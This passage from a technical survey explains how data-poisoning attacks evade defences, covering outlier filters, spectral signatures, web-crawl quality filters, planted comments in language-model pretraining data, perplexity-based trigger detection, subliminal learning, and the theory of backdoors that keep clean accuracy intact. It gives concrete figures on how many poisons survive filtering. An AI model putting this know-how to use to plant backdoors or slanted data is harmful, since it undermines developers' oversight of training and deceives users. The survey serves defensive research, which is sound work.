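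Two ideas account for most of the improvement. Koh and colleagues put the poisons close together, because the results of three of the filters depend on the other examples in the data. The nearest-neighbour filter accepts a clustered poison because it has other poisons nearby. The loss filter's model tends to fit a cluster, because fitting one member fits them all. A cluster also tends to pull the subspace filter's main directions towards itself. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering does not weaken the attack in theory, for the linear classifiers they studied and a fixed, convex feasible set. Under those conditions, copies of just two points, one in each class, can do whatever a more varied set of the same number of poisons can. Deleting exact duplicates helps a defender little, because slight random variation makes the copies differ.

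The centre-distance and slab filters are harder to fool this way, because a few poisons barely move an average. Against them, Koh and colleagues searched for the most harmful points inside the feasible set. To get past the loss filter as well, they had the attacker first pick "decoy" weights, which do badly on the test data but still fit most of the clean training data, and then look for poisons that steer training towards them. If the attack works, the poisons fit the resulting model well and have low loss. The earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues lacked this step and reached only 10.0% error on the emails against the loss filter.

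Some filters limited the attack far more than others. Without the centre-distance filter, the attacker could change the model without limit. The slab and loss filters each reduced the error by a few percentage points. Removing the subspace and nearest-neighbour filters would have made no difference. On the digits, the slab filter mattered most. With 1 poisoned example per 100, one of the attacks reached 4% error without the slab filter and had almost no effect with it. Having to evade the filters therefore makes this attack much weaker than an attack on unfiltered data, but it can still ruin the classifier on the emails and reviews.

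The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training set, the test set and the defender's training method. When Koh and colleagues trained the defender's model with a different algorithm or loss function, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage significantly. The loss filter depends on the exact model that the defender trains, so an attacker who guesses that model wrongly has trouble predicting which poisons will pass. Regularisation, which makes the model smoother by penalising large weights, generally increased the damage when the defender used the centre-distance filter, because a heavily regularised model is less able to fit both the clean examples and the poisons.

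These poisons also might not get past a person checking the data. Koh and colleagues controlled the labels and did not require them to be correct, and a list of word counts that passes the filter may not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

### Filters on a network's internal activations

Outlier filters on raw pixels work poorly on photographs, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. Defenders of neural networks therefore look for outliers in the trained model's internal activations. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed the best-known filter of this kind.

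The defender first trains a network on the whole suspicious dataset. Then, for each label, software takes the activations of all the examples with that label and subtracts their average. It finds the direction $v$ in which the remaining differences vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each example $x$ receives the score

$$s(x)=\big((f(x)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

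where $f(x)$ is its activations and $\bar f$ the average for its label. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Filters that remove outliers work if the poisons form a separate group in the activations. Poisons in a dirty-label backdoor tend to form one, because the network can fit the wrong labels only by representing the trigger strongly. Tran and colleagues could often delete every poison, and the retrained network misclassified pictures with the trigger at a rate within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. They argued that an attacker who wants to avoid detection must either rule out such traces or show that training never produces them. Whether this is possible in principle is a separate question from whether particular attacks achieve it.

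The variance shows when the filter should fail. If a share $p$ of the examples with one label sits at a distance $d$ from the others, it adds

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

to the variance along that direction. The direction $v$ points at the poisons only if this stands out against the ordinary differences between clean examples. When 10% of a class is poisoned, the added variance is 0.09 $d^2$. With 20 poisons among 5,000 pictures, as in the *Checkerboard* attack on CIFAR-10, it is about 0.004 $d^2$, so the poisons would have to be almost five times as far away to stand out equally well. An attacker can thus evade the filter with fewer poisons or with poisons that lie closer to the clean examples.

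*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) took the second route, using poisons with correct labels and no visible trigger. In the test, each target class had 100 poisons among about 800 pictures, and the defender knew which class to examine, which a real defender would not. The filter flagged 135 pictures per class. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisons, and in the best case it found almost half. Picking 135 pictures at random would have found more than a dozen, so in most cases the poisons must have looked more typical of their class than the average clean picture did. The paper's explanation is that the activations of the poisons and the clean pictures barely separate.

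Wrong labels produce the strongest separation between poisoned and clean data, so avoiding them helps an attacker fool this filter, but the attacker then usually needs more poisons. Adding poisons to one class makes the group easier to find, unless they blend in as well as these did. Dirty-label attacks remain common in other settings, where the filter is still useful. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the filter to models that process program code and examines attacks that succeed 100% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned.

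### Choosing how much damage to give up

In all these attacks, the filter is a hard limit and the attacker does as much damage as possible inside it. An attacker who doesn't know the filter may prefer to give up some damage for safety. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, study this choice for regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price. Their attacker maximises

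$$\alpha\,L(\hat\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,R$$

where $L(\hat\theta)$ is the poisoned model's error on clean data and $R$ is the risk of detection. Both are rescaled so that neither swamps the other. With α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1, mostly about stealth.

The risk $R$ depends on how far the poisons lie from the line that a clean model would draw. Clean points scatter around this line, typically by a distance σ. For a single poison at a distance $d$ above or below the line, $R$ is proportional to

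$$(d^2-\sigma^2)^2$$

The risk is zero when $d=\sigma$, so the safest poison for the attacker is about as far off the line as an ordinary clean point. At $3\sigma$, the risk is 64 times as high as on the line. A cautious attacker would therefore choose points that look like normal noise. These points still pull the line towards them if they are consistently placed on one side, whereas a poison exactly on the line would be harmless.

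Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tried this on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances, with poisons making up as much as 45% of the training set. They justify such high rates by noting that factories often buy many identical sensors, so an attacker who breaks into one can break into the others with little extra effort. The attacker did not know which defence the victim used. The main test included three defences. TRIM repeatedly fits a model to the examples with the smallest errors and discards the rest. Huber regression gives large errors less weight than usual. SEVER scores examples by how unusual their gradients are.

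Without a defence, the model's error rose with α, so stealth reduced the damage. Most of the stealthy poisons got past the defences, and at α = 0.1 most of the defences left the model with a higher error than no defence. In a simple one-feature example of how this can happen, TRIM deleted several clean points and none of the poisons, because the poisons had smaller errors than the clean points at the edges.

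The test exaggerates the failure somewhat. The defences that delete points use a deletion rate fixed in advance, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set to 40% for every poison rate. If 10% of the data are poisons, a filter that catches all of them will also delete clean examples amounting to 30% of the dataset. When the poisons do little harm, that loss alone may explain why the defended model does worse. A defender who expected few poisons and deleted few points would probably have done better, at least against small attacks.

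Their own defence, BayesClean, avoids this setting. It fits a model that estimates its own uncertainty, then deletes points too far from the model's predictions relative to that uncertainty. Poisons that conflict with the clean data make the model less certain, so the accepted range widens as the poison rate grows, and the defence deletes fewer clean points by mistake. BayesClean did better than most other defences when poisons made up more than 20% to 30% of the data, including against stealthy attacks. But the attacks were designed against an unprotected model. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could try to keep poisons inside its accepted range, much as Koh and colleagues tried to keep theirs inside the feasible sets of their filters.

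### Changing which features occur together

Outlier filters remove unusual examples, but an attacker can poison a dataset using only ordinary ones, by changing how often two features occur together. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) call this associative poisoning and use it against image-generation models in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*.

Take an invented set of 10,000 portraits in which half the people smile and a fifth wear glasses, with no connection between the two. The attacker wants a model that draws people with glasses as happier than others, so the attacker gives glasses to 500 smiling people who had none and takes them away from 500 people who were not smiling:

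| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, with glasses | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Smiling, without glasses | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Not smiling, with glasses | 1,000 | 500 |
| Not smiling, without glasses | 4,000 | 4,500 |

Half the people still smile and a fifth still wear glasses, but 75% of those with glasses now smile, up from 50%. Mohus and colleagues measure the connection with Matthews correlation, which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always go together. If two features are unrelated at first, and the attacker raises the share of examples that have both by δ, the correlation becomes

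$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the shares of examples that have each feature. In the example, δ is 0.05 and the correlation is 0.25.

Mohus and colleagues grade poisoning attacks by the statistics they disturb. A Level-0 attack changes the number of examples, so a defender who knows the size of the clean dataset can detect it by counting. A Level-1 attack keeps the size but changes how often some feature occurs. A Level-2 attack, such as associative poisoning, keeps both and changes only how often pairs of features occur together. To detect it, a defender has to know how often each pair should occur together. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and a test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 5,000 of them in clean data. The attacker may also choose a feature that nobody has labelled, so the defender has no figures to compare.

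Mohus and colleagues trained two image generators on datasets of faces and of food. They report that the attack substantially changed which features appeared together in the generated images, while each feature stayed about as common as before and image quality remained comparable.

Stealth here requires altering a large share of the dataset. Because the attacker may not change how many people wear glasses in the portrait example, they can at most make all 2,000 glasses wearers smile. This gives a correlation of 0.5 and requires altering 2,000 portraits, a fifth of the dataset. Even the modest version above needs 10%, far more than the backdoors in earlier sections. The attacker must also be able to edit existing examples, which is harder than adding new ones.

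The grades measure only one kind of stealth. The attacks by Koh and colleagues add examples, so they are graded Level 0, the easiest to detect, yet they passed all five outlier filters. A defender who scrapes emails or reviews from the web doesn't know how many a clean dataset would contain, and would not notice a few per cent more. Associative poisoning, at Level 2, could still fail a visual check if the added glasses looked pasted on.

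## Passing the quality filters of language-model training data

Unlike outlier filters, most automatic checks on a language model's training text are meant to remove spam, broken pages and repetition. Poison on the web still has to pass these checks, so they impose an unintended stealth requirement. Some kinds of poison almost never get through, while others pass about as often as ordinary text.

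### From web page to training text

Most developers start from a crawl, a huge collection of pages that a program downloads by following links. Common Crawl, the best-known public one, stores each page as the server sent it, without running the page's scripts. Software then extracts the main text and drops menus and headers. Later steps remove repeated documents, text in unwanted languages and low-quality text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *CuraWeb* how many documents were left after each step in building an English collection at the company Meituan. They did not test poisoned documents, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from how each step works.

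| Step | Documents left, in billions | Poison it tends to remove | Poison it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction (starting point) | 184.9 | Text in menus and headers | Text in the body of a page |
| Removal of exact duplicates | 41.4 | Identical copies of a page | One message placed on many different pages |
| Blocklist of web addresses | 39.1 | Anything on known spam or adult sites | Anything on an ordinary site |
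| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 34.2 | Random characters, very short pages | Fluent prose |
| Model that scores quality and safety | 23.2 | Incoherent, unfinished or abusive pages | Well-written false claims |

Exact deduplication removed 66% of the documents collected for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, and 86% of those in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic pages. An attacker who publishes the same page a thousand times therefore usually ends up with one poisoned copy in the training set. *RefinedGAW* also drops extracted texts of 300 characters or fewer.

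Near-duplicates take more work to find. A method called MinHash treats each document as a set of short word sequences and estimates how much two sets overlap:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take far too long. Deduplication software instead applies a fixed hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Two documents have the same smallest result with probability $J$. Repeating this with a few dozen hash functions gives each document a short signature, and the fraction of positions where two signatures match is a good estimate of $J$.

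If the software compares sequences of five words, two 500-word pages that differ in a single word near the middle share 491 of 501 sequences, so $J$ is 0.98 and the software removes one page. Two otherwise different 500-word pages that contain the same 37-word paragraph share 33 of 959 sequences, so $J$ is 0.03 and the software keeps both. Near-duplicate removal therefore catches nearly identical mass-produced pages but not a paragraph repeated across different pages. *Olmo 3* adds a third stage that looks for passages repeated across documents, which could catch the paragraph.

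Li and colleagues found that pages built from one template often escaped MinHash because their details differed, as with salary calculators for each American state. They added a second comparison based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Even after refinement, 28% of its matches in the most similar range were mistakes, which gives developers a reason to delete cautiously. An attacker's copies may also have some effect even if they are removed. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese text, keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates but offers higher training weights for documents from larger groups, with a cap for very large groups that look like spam.

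The rules in the fourth row of the table are simple counts, such as the share of characters that are letters. Random text fails several of them, but so do many pages of mathematics. The traditional rules would have kept only 12.7 billion documents, so Li and colleagues loosened some and dropped others. Filtering therefore relies more on a small model, which they trained to imitate GPT-4o's quality ratings. The model scores each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and they drop any page that scores too low on one of the four. The safety score should remove poisons that contain abuse or dangerous instructions, but it would not catch a polite lie about a product.

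These filters also protect less if developers relax them. The full pipeline behind the well-known DCLM-Baseline dataset keeps about 2.1% of Common Crawl's text, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. With at least 330 million parameters and enough training, the models trained on the unfiltered sample did best. Larger models also coped well when the researchers mixed in documents of random letters. The tests measured average performance on ordinary text, which a backdoor can leave intact, so they provide little evidence about safety. The researchers mention that somebody could construct harmful text that looks like high-quality data, and report finding no large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

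### What share of planted comments would survive

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much text from outsiders passes all these steps. They studied public comments, which a site's visitors write and its owner may never read. To avoid harming anyone, they posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering software behind Olmo 3. Their analysis, HALFLIFE, multiplies together the shares of pages that pass each stage.

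| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages still left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page survives the rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page survives the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page survives the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference. The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%, but the stages multiply to 0.13%. The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Survival also did not significantly improve when a language model rewrote the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed. Both results suggest that whether a comment stays depends on the page around it, because the filters score whole documents and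 a 37-word comment hardly changes the score of a long article.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. The comparison is rough, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of a finished dataset. The filters delete most pages, so the poisoned share of the finished dataset would be higher than 0.13%. But the 0.13% figure applies only if the attacker reaches every page with comments. In a separate count, only 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account, which would reduce the figure to about 0.03%. Moderation and spam protection that don't show in a stored page would reduce it further.

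Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. To get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would write only about 6,300 comments. That is probably too low, because the 250 poisons were whole documents of about 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. Matching the amount of text would take about 8,400 surviving comments, or over 200,000 planted ones. Nobody has tested whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more for poisons this short.

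To test whether such text changes a model, they then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Without poison, the largest model gave the higher probability to the favoured company in 52.5% of comparisons. This rose to 63.7% when 0.001% of its training tokens were poisoned, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. Making the poison look natural barely weakened it. Exchanges laid out like a chat transcript raised the largest model's preference by 19.0 points, and the same exchanges without speaker labels raised it by 18.2.

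Most of this effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models into assistants on clean data. The largest model kept a shift of 2 to 3 points. Each score comes from 60 comparisons, 20 for each of three pairs of companies, so 3 points is about two comparisons and could easily be chance. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the share fell as model size increased. At least for slanted opinions, poisoned data that passes the filters may still have little influence on the finished assistant.

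Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with four kinds of poison, on pages that had passed the filters. Poison meant to produce gibberish survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, and poison meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. False claims about companies survived in 65.3%. For the fourth kind, meant to unlock harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger survived in 6.7%. Rewriting thus removes most poison that depends on exact characters but keeps most poison that depends on meaning.

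Graf and colleagues conclude that outsiders can poison pretraining data at a practical scale. But their estimate comes from simulation and a single pipeline, and the crawlers of large AI companies may collect and filter text differently. A pipeline that drops comments during extraction, as *RefinedGAW* does, would block almost all poisoning through comments. Graf and colleagues also examined online advertisements, another kind of third-party text, which are already blocked. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

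### Words that make a sentence less natural

Quality filters score a page as a whole, but many backdoors in text use a trigger of one or two odd words. ONION, a defence by Qi and colleagues, looks for those words directly. *RAP* (2021), a paper on a rival defence, summarises the idea. A meaningless word in a natural sentence makes the sentence much harder for a language model to predict, so its perplexity rises, and deleting the word brings the perplexity down again. ONION deletes each word in turn and computes the score that *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) writes as

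$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ its perplexity without word $i$. A word whose score exceeds a threshold is a suspected trigger, and ONION removes it.

Take a sentence of ten words, each of which the language model gave a probability of 1 in 50. Its perplexity is 50. Now insert a nonsense word with a probability of one in a million, and assume for simplicity that the other probabilities stay the same. The perplexity becomes

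$$\exp\!\left(\frac{10\ln 50+\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{11}\right)\approx 123$$

Deleting the nonsense word brings the perplexity back to 50, which gives that word a score of 73. Deleting any other word raises the perplexity to about 135, for a score of −12. The same insertion in a 200-word text would raise the perplexity only from 50 to about 52.5, so the method works best when applied to one sentence at a time.

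Qi and colleagues designed ONION to clean the inputs to a finished model, but a developer can run the same test on training data. ONION catches rare-word triggers well and other triggers badly. When the trigger in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* was a sentence structure, ONION missed far more poisoned examples than it found. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) compares several attacks on language models after ONION had cleaned the inputs. On news articles, an attack called CBA succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time, depending on the model. Paraesthesia, which uses an emotional style as its trigger, succeeded at least 98% of the time, and an attack called Sleeper succeeded 100% of the time.

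In line with these results, attackers have moved toward triggers that no single word carries. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as a fixed inserted word, from meta-triggers, which are general properties of the text such as its syntax or topic. Deleting one word at a time does not expose a meta-trigger. Fendley and colleagues add that almost all published attacks insert or replace words, and that poisoning by deletion is hardly studied. Deletion would also leave no odd word for a fluency filter to find.

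A nonsense word almost never occurs by accident, so a backdoor triggered by one stays inactive until the attacker uses the word. If the trigger is instead an emotional style or a common topic, some ordinary users will probably activate the backdoor and notice the odd answer. A rarer style or topic lowers that risk, but a reviewer is then more likely to wonder why it appears so often in the training data.

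ONION also needs a lot of compute, since a text of 200 words takes 201 perplexity calculations. That rules it out for trillions of words of web text, but it is practical for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples.

### Screening a few thousand examples

Developers can run several checks on every example in a small dataset. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested how well such checks work on data that users contribute. Their attacker submits ordinary-looking mathematics questions and answers that make the finished model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. With 100 poisoned examples, the attacker could recover 8.4% of one model's training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

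Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisons into 5,040 benign examples and tested four filters. Three were text anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK. Each ran on the instructions alone, on the responses alone and on both together, and flagged the most unusual 2% of examples. The fourth was a language model that judged whether each example suited the task, answered the question and respected safety and privacy. Furukawa and Oprea write that most of these ten configurations found no poison, but in their table only five found none. CVDD did best when run only on responses. It found 38.8% of the poisons, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisons, for a combined F1 score of 0.378 (a perfect filter scores 1).

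Most of the others did no better than guessing. SIK on responses found 2% of the poisons, about what flagging 2% of the examples at random would find. The language-model judge found 4.1% of the poisons, but it flagged so many examples that only 1.7% of those flagged were poisons, slightly below the poisons' share of the whole set.

Even CVDD fails as an automatic filter, because most of the poisons would remain. It looks more useful as a first step before human review. It flagged about 103 examples, of which roughly 38 were poisons. One person could read all 103 in an hour or two, and might well notice a pattern among 38 poisons from the same attack. But the developer would first have to know to run CVDD on responses, since it found nothing when run on instructions.

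Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which may also have hidden the most obvious clue, repetition. On instructions alone, DATE found 40% of the remaining poisons with a precision of 2%, which fits two hits among about 100 flagged examples. If two hits are 40%, only about five different poisoned instructions were left, so the 100 poisons apparently repeated each one about 20 times. Counting repeated instructions might have exposed them, but it would also flag common requests from honest users, and an attacker who knew about the count could vary the wording.

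### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these checks rely on something in the poisoned text pointing to the attacker's goal. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case, which they called subliminal learning, where nothing visible does. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Afterwards, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

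The effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters after training on data with no apparent connection to spelling. Backdoors can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

The usual explanation requires teacher and student to start from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, attribute it to a theoretical analysis by Cloud and colleagues, and a simplified version is short. Let θ be the parameters both models start from, and let the teacher's be θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For an input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A training step of size η that moves the student's output towards the teacher's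 changes the student's parameters by $\eta J_x^\top J_x\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J_x^\top J_x\Delta\right)=\eta\,\|J_x\Delta\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever $x$ is about, so training the student to imitate the teacher on number lists also moves it slightly towards the teacher's other behaviours. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting parameters, because its derivatives are different.

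Tang and colleagues tested this condition on small models with 160 million to about a billion parameters. They varied what teacher and student had in common, trained students under many settings, and counted how often a student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any student in a control group did.

| What teacher and student have in common (160-million-parameter models, except the last row) | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
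|---|---|---|
| They are copies of the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared model, but it is then usually small. This partly contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must share their starting parameters.

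Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer without LoRA, but in a model about 40 times smaller, so both findings may hold for the models tested.

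An attack using subliminal learning would face constraints that most other poisoning attacks don't. The attacker would need to know the victim's base model, and in these experiments the teacher wrote all of the student's training data. The signal is also easy to damage. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites work in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed it. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the signal depends on a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, and leaving those out of training removes most of the effect.

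The data may also contain statistical traces that a person would miss. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Students trained on these lists acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in the 160-million-parameter models and 5% to 36% in larger ones. A defender could in principle compare the data's number frequencies with those of an untampered copy of the teacher, but would need that copy and a reason to make the comparison.

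### Knowing where the data came from

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack on fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. They recommend combining such defences with provenance and audits of the trained model.

Provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from and who could have changed it, helps because it does not depend on the content. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can write without an account. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls, since visitor text added between crawls is riskier than text that was always there.

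A developer who crowdsources data can limit how many examples each contributor supplies. If the limit is five, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned examples must control 20 accounts, however innocent the examples look. When another model wrote the data, the developer can record which model it was and avoid training on output from an unknown model that shares a base with the one being trained. If the supplier truthfully reports which model it used, this removes the condition under which subliminal learning is strongest.

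Tracking provenance limits which data an attacker can reach, and it lets a developer who later finds one poisoned example remove everything else from the same source. But it can't show that a known source is honest, and an attacker can break into a trusted supplier's systems. Auditing the trained model can catch some of the remaining attacks, because an audit looks for the behaviour that poisoning causes and doesn't need to recognise the poisoned data.

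## Keeping accuracy on clean data intact

An audit of a trained model usually starts with its accuracy on examples held out of training. If that accuracy is too low, nobody will deploy the model, and the attack fails even if the poisoned data passed every annotator and filter. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the user may base the minimum accuracy on experience, on a simpler model trained in-house, or on a contract with the company that does the training.

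None of these sources shows what accuracy honest training would have achieved. If the contract requires 90% and honest training would have reached 93%, the attacker can reduce accuracy by up to 3 points without breaching the contract. This gap is the tolerance τ in the attacker's optimisation problem. Neither side knows its exact size, because the user doesn't know what honest training would have achieved and the attacker cannot see the user's held-out data.

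A cap on lost clean-data accuracy defeats most availability attacks, because their only aim is to reduce accuracy. Photographers who publish unlearnable examples are an exception, because they want the trainer to end up with a useless model.

Backdoors and targeted attacks easily stay under the cap on accuracy loss because they change the model's answers on inputs that an ordinary test set doesn't contain. BadNets on digits, *Poison Frogs* and Sleeper Agent all lower clean accuracy by about 0.2 points or less. According to *Fragile Giants* (2024), targeted attacks avoid detection by keeping accuracy high on all inputs other than their targets.

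### Why two behaviours fit in one model

A linear classifier multiplies three features by three weights and answers "positive" if the sum is above zero. In every real example, the third feature is 0 and the sign of the first feature determines the true label. The weights (1, 0, 0) classify every real example correctly, and so do (1, 0, 5), because the third feature contributes nothing to the sum. An attacker takes the negative example (−1, 2, 0) and changes its third feature to 1. With the weights (1, 0, 0) the sum is still −1, but with (1, 0, 5) it is 4, so the answer becomes "positive". Training on such examples with the label "positive" raises the third weight, and no test on real examples can reveal that increase.

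Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this idea into a measure called memorization capacity. It counts how many extra answers a family of models can store on top of the correct ones. A family can memorize $k$ sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ if, for every way of assigning a label $b_i$ to each set, it contains a classifier $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all }x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

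$\mathcal D$ is the distribution of real data and $h^*$ is the correct classifier. The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$. For linear classifiers with $d$ features, the capacity is at least $d-s$ when the real data vary in only $s$ independent directions, so it is at least 1 in the example above.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if and only if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that a permitted trigger can produce. A capacity of $k$ lets the attacker plant $k$ backdoors at once. The number of poisons the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the model family and the desired success rate, and does not grow with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later found a similar result in language models, which this theory does not cover. If the model has enough unused directions, a random one will probably work as the trigger, so the attacker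 may not need to know the data.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, reduce the number of poisons to one. They prove that if the real data do not vary at all along the poison's direction, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same answers on real data as a clean one. The attack then satisfies any cap on lost accuracy, however strict. If the data do use that direction a little, the poison must be longer to outweigh them. For linear classification its length $r$ must satisfy

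$$r>\frac12\left(ncR+\sqrt{n^2c^2R^2+\frac4C}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples, $R$ the greatest length any of them may have, $c$ the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between the poison and a clean example, and $C$ a training setting that weighs errors against large weights. With 10,000 examples, $c=0.05$ and $C=1$, the poison must be about 500 times as long as $R$, and a filter that removes points far from the centre of their class would delete it at once. The formula covers the worst case, and Peinemann and colleagues report that much shorter poisons were enough on real datasets. They did not study whether their poisons evade filters.

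In some learning problems, any backdoor lowers accuracy on clean data. Manoj and Blum give the example of linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with data that fill a convex region without gaps. Every classifier that differs from the correct one then makes mistakes on clean data. For instance, if the points are spread evenly over a disc, rotating the boundary by 1.8 degrees changes the answer for 1% of them. A user who can't notice a loss of 0.1 percentage points would miss a rotation of 0.18 degrees, but that rotation would make a poor backdoor because it changes the answers only for points right beside the boundary.

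Poisoning can hide errors in a model that is more flexible than its task requires, even when the data have no gaps. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct answer switches once, from negative to positive, but the model can switch up to nine times. Giving a single number the wrong answer and then returning to the right one takes two switches, so the eight spare switches can hide at least four wrong answers. A random test example has no chance of hitting any of those exact numbers. Deep networks usually have far more parameters than their task needs, so they probably have plenty of this spare capacity.

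### Training that exposes the conflict

A backdoor that doesn't reduce clean accuracy can still raise the loss in adversarial training, where the model must classify each example correctly under every permitted change, such as any change within a small perturbation budget. Suppose a poisoned example is a picture of a 7 with a faint trigger and the label 8. To fit the ordinary 7s in the training set, the model must output 7 on all their permitted variations, including those with the trigger, but to fit the poisoned example it must output 8 on nearly the same picture. No classifier can do both, so the training loss stays high.

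Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, a learner can use this conflict to obtain a classifier without the backdoor or to reject the training set as corrupted. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the adversarial training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples. The method requires the learner to know which triggers the attacker may use, and the computation may be infeasible for some models. Their framework also assumes that poisoned examples have wrong labels, so the result does not cover clean-label attacks.

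Under similar assumptions, Manoj and Blum show that filtering out backdoor examples and learning robustly are nearly the same problem. A filter that deletes enough poisons and keeps almost all clean examples solves the learning problem, because the defender can run adversarial training on what remains. Conversely, a method that learns a backdoor-free classifier from poisoned data yields a filter, intuitively because the defender can delete the examples whose labels contradict that classifier. The equivalence is not exact because the learning method must tolerate twice the share of poisons that the filter will face, which they consider a limitation of their proof. Where both results apply, a developer cannot avoid the difficulty of finding poisons by choosing a cleverer training method.

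### When clean accuracy has to fall

A model gives one answer to each input, so a backdoor costs accuracy wherever the poisons land among real examples. An idealised calculation shows how much. Suppose real positive examples follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 along the trigger's direction. The poisons follow the same curve, shifted by $s$, and carry the label "negative". If poisons make up a share ρ of these examples, the most accurate classifier answers "negative" wherever poisons outnumber real examples, which is beyond the point

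$$z=\frac s2+\frac1s\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

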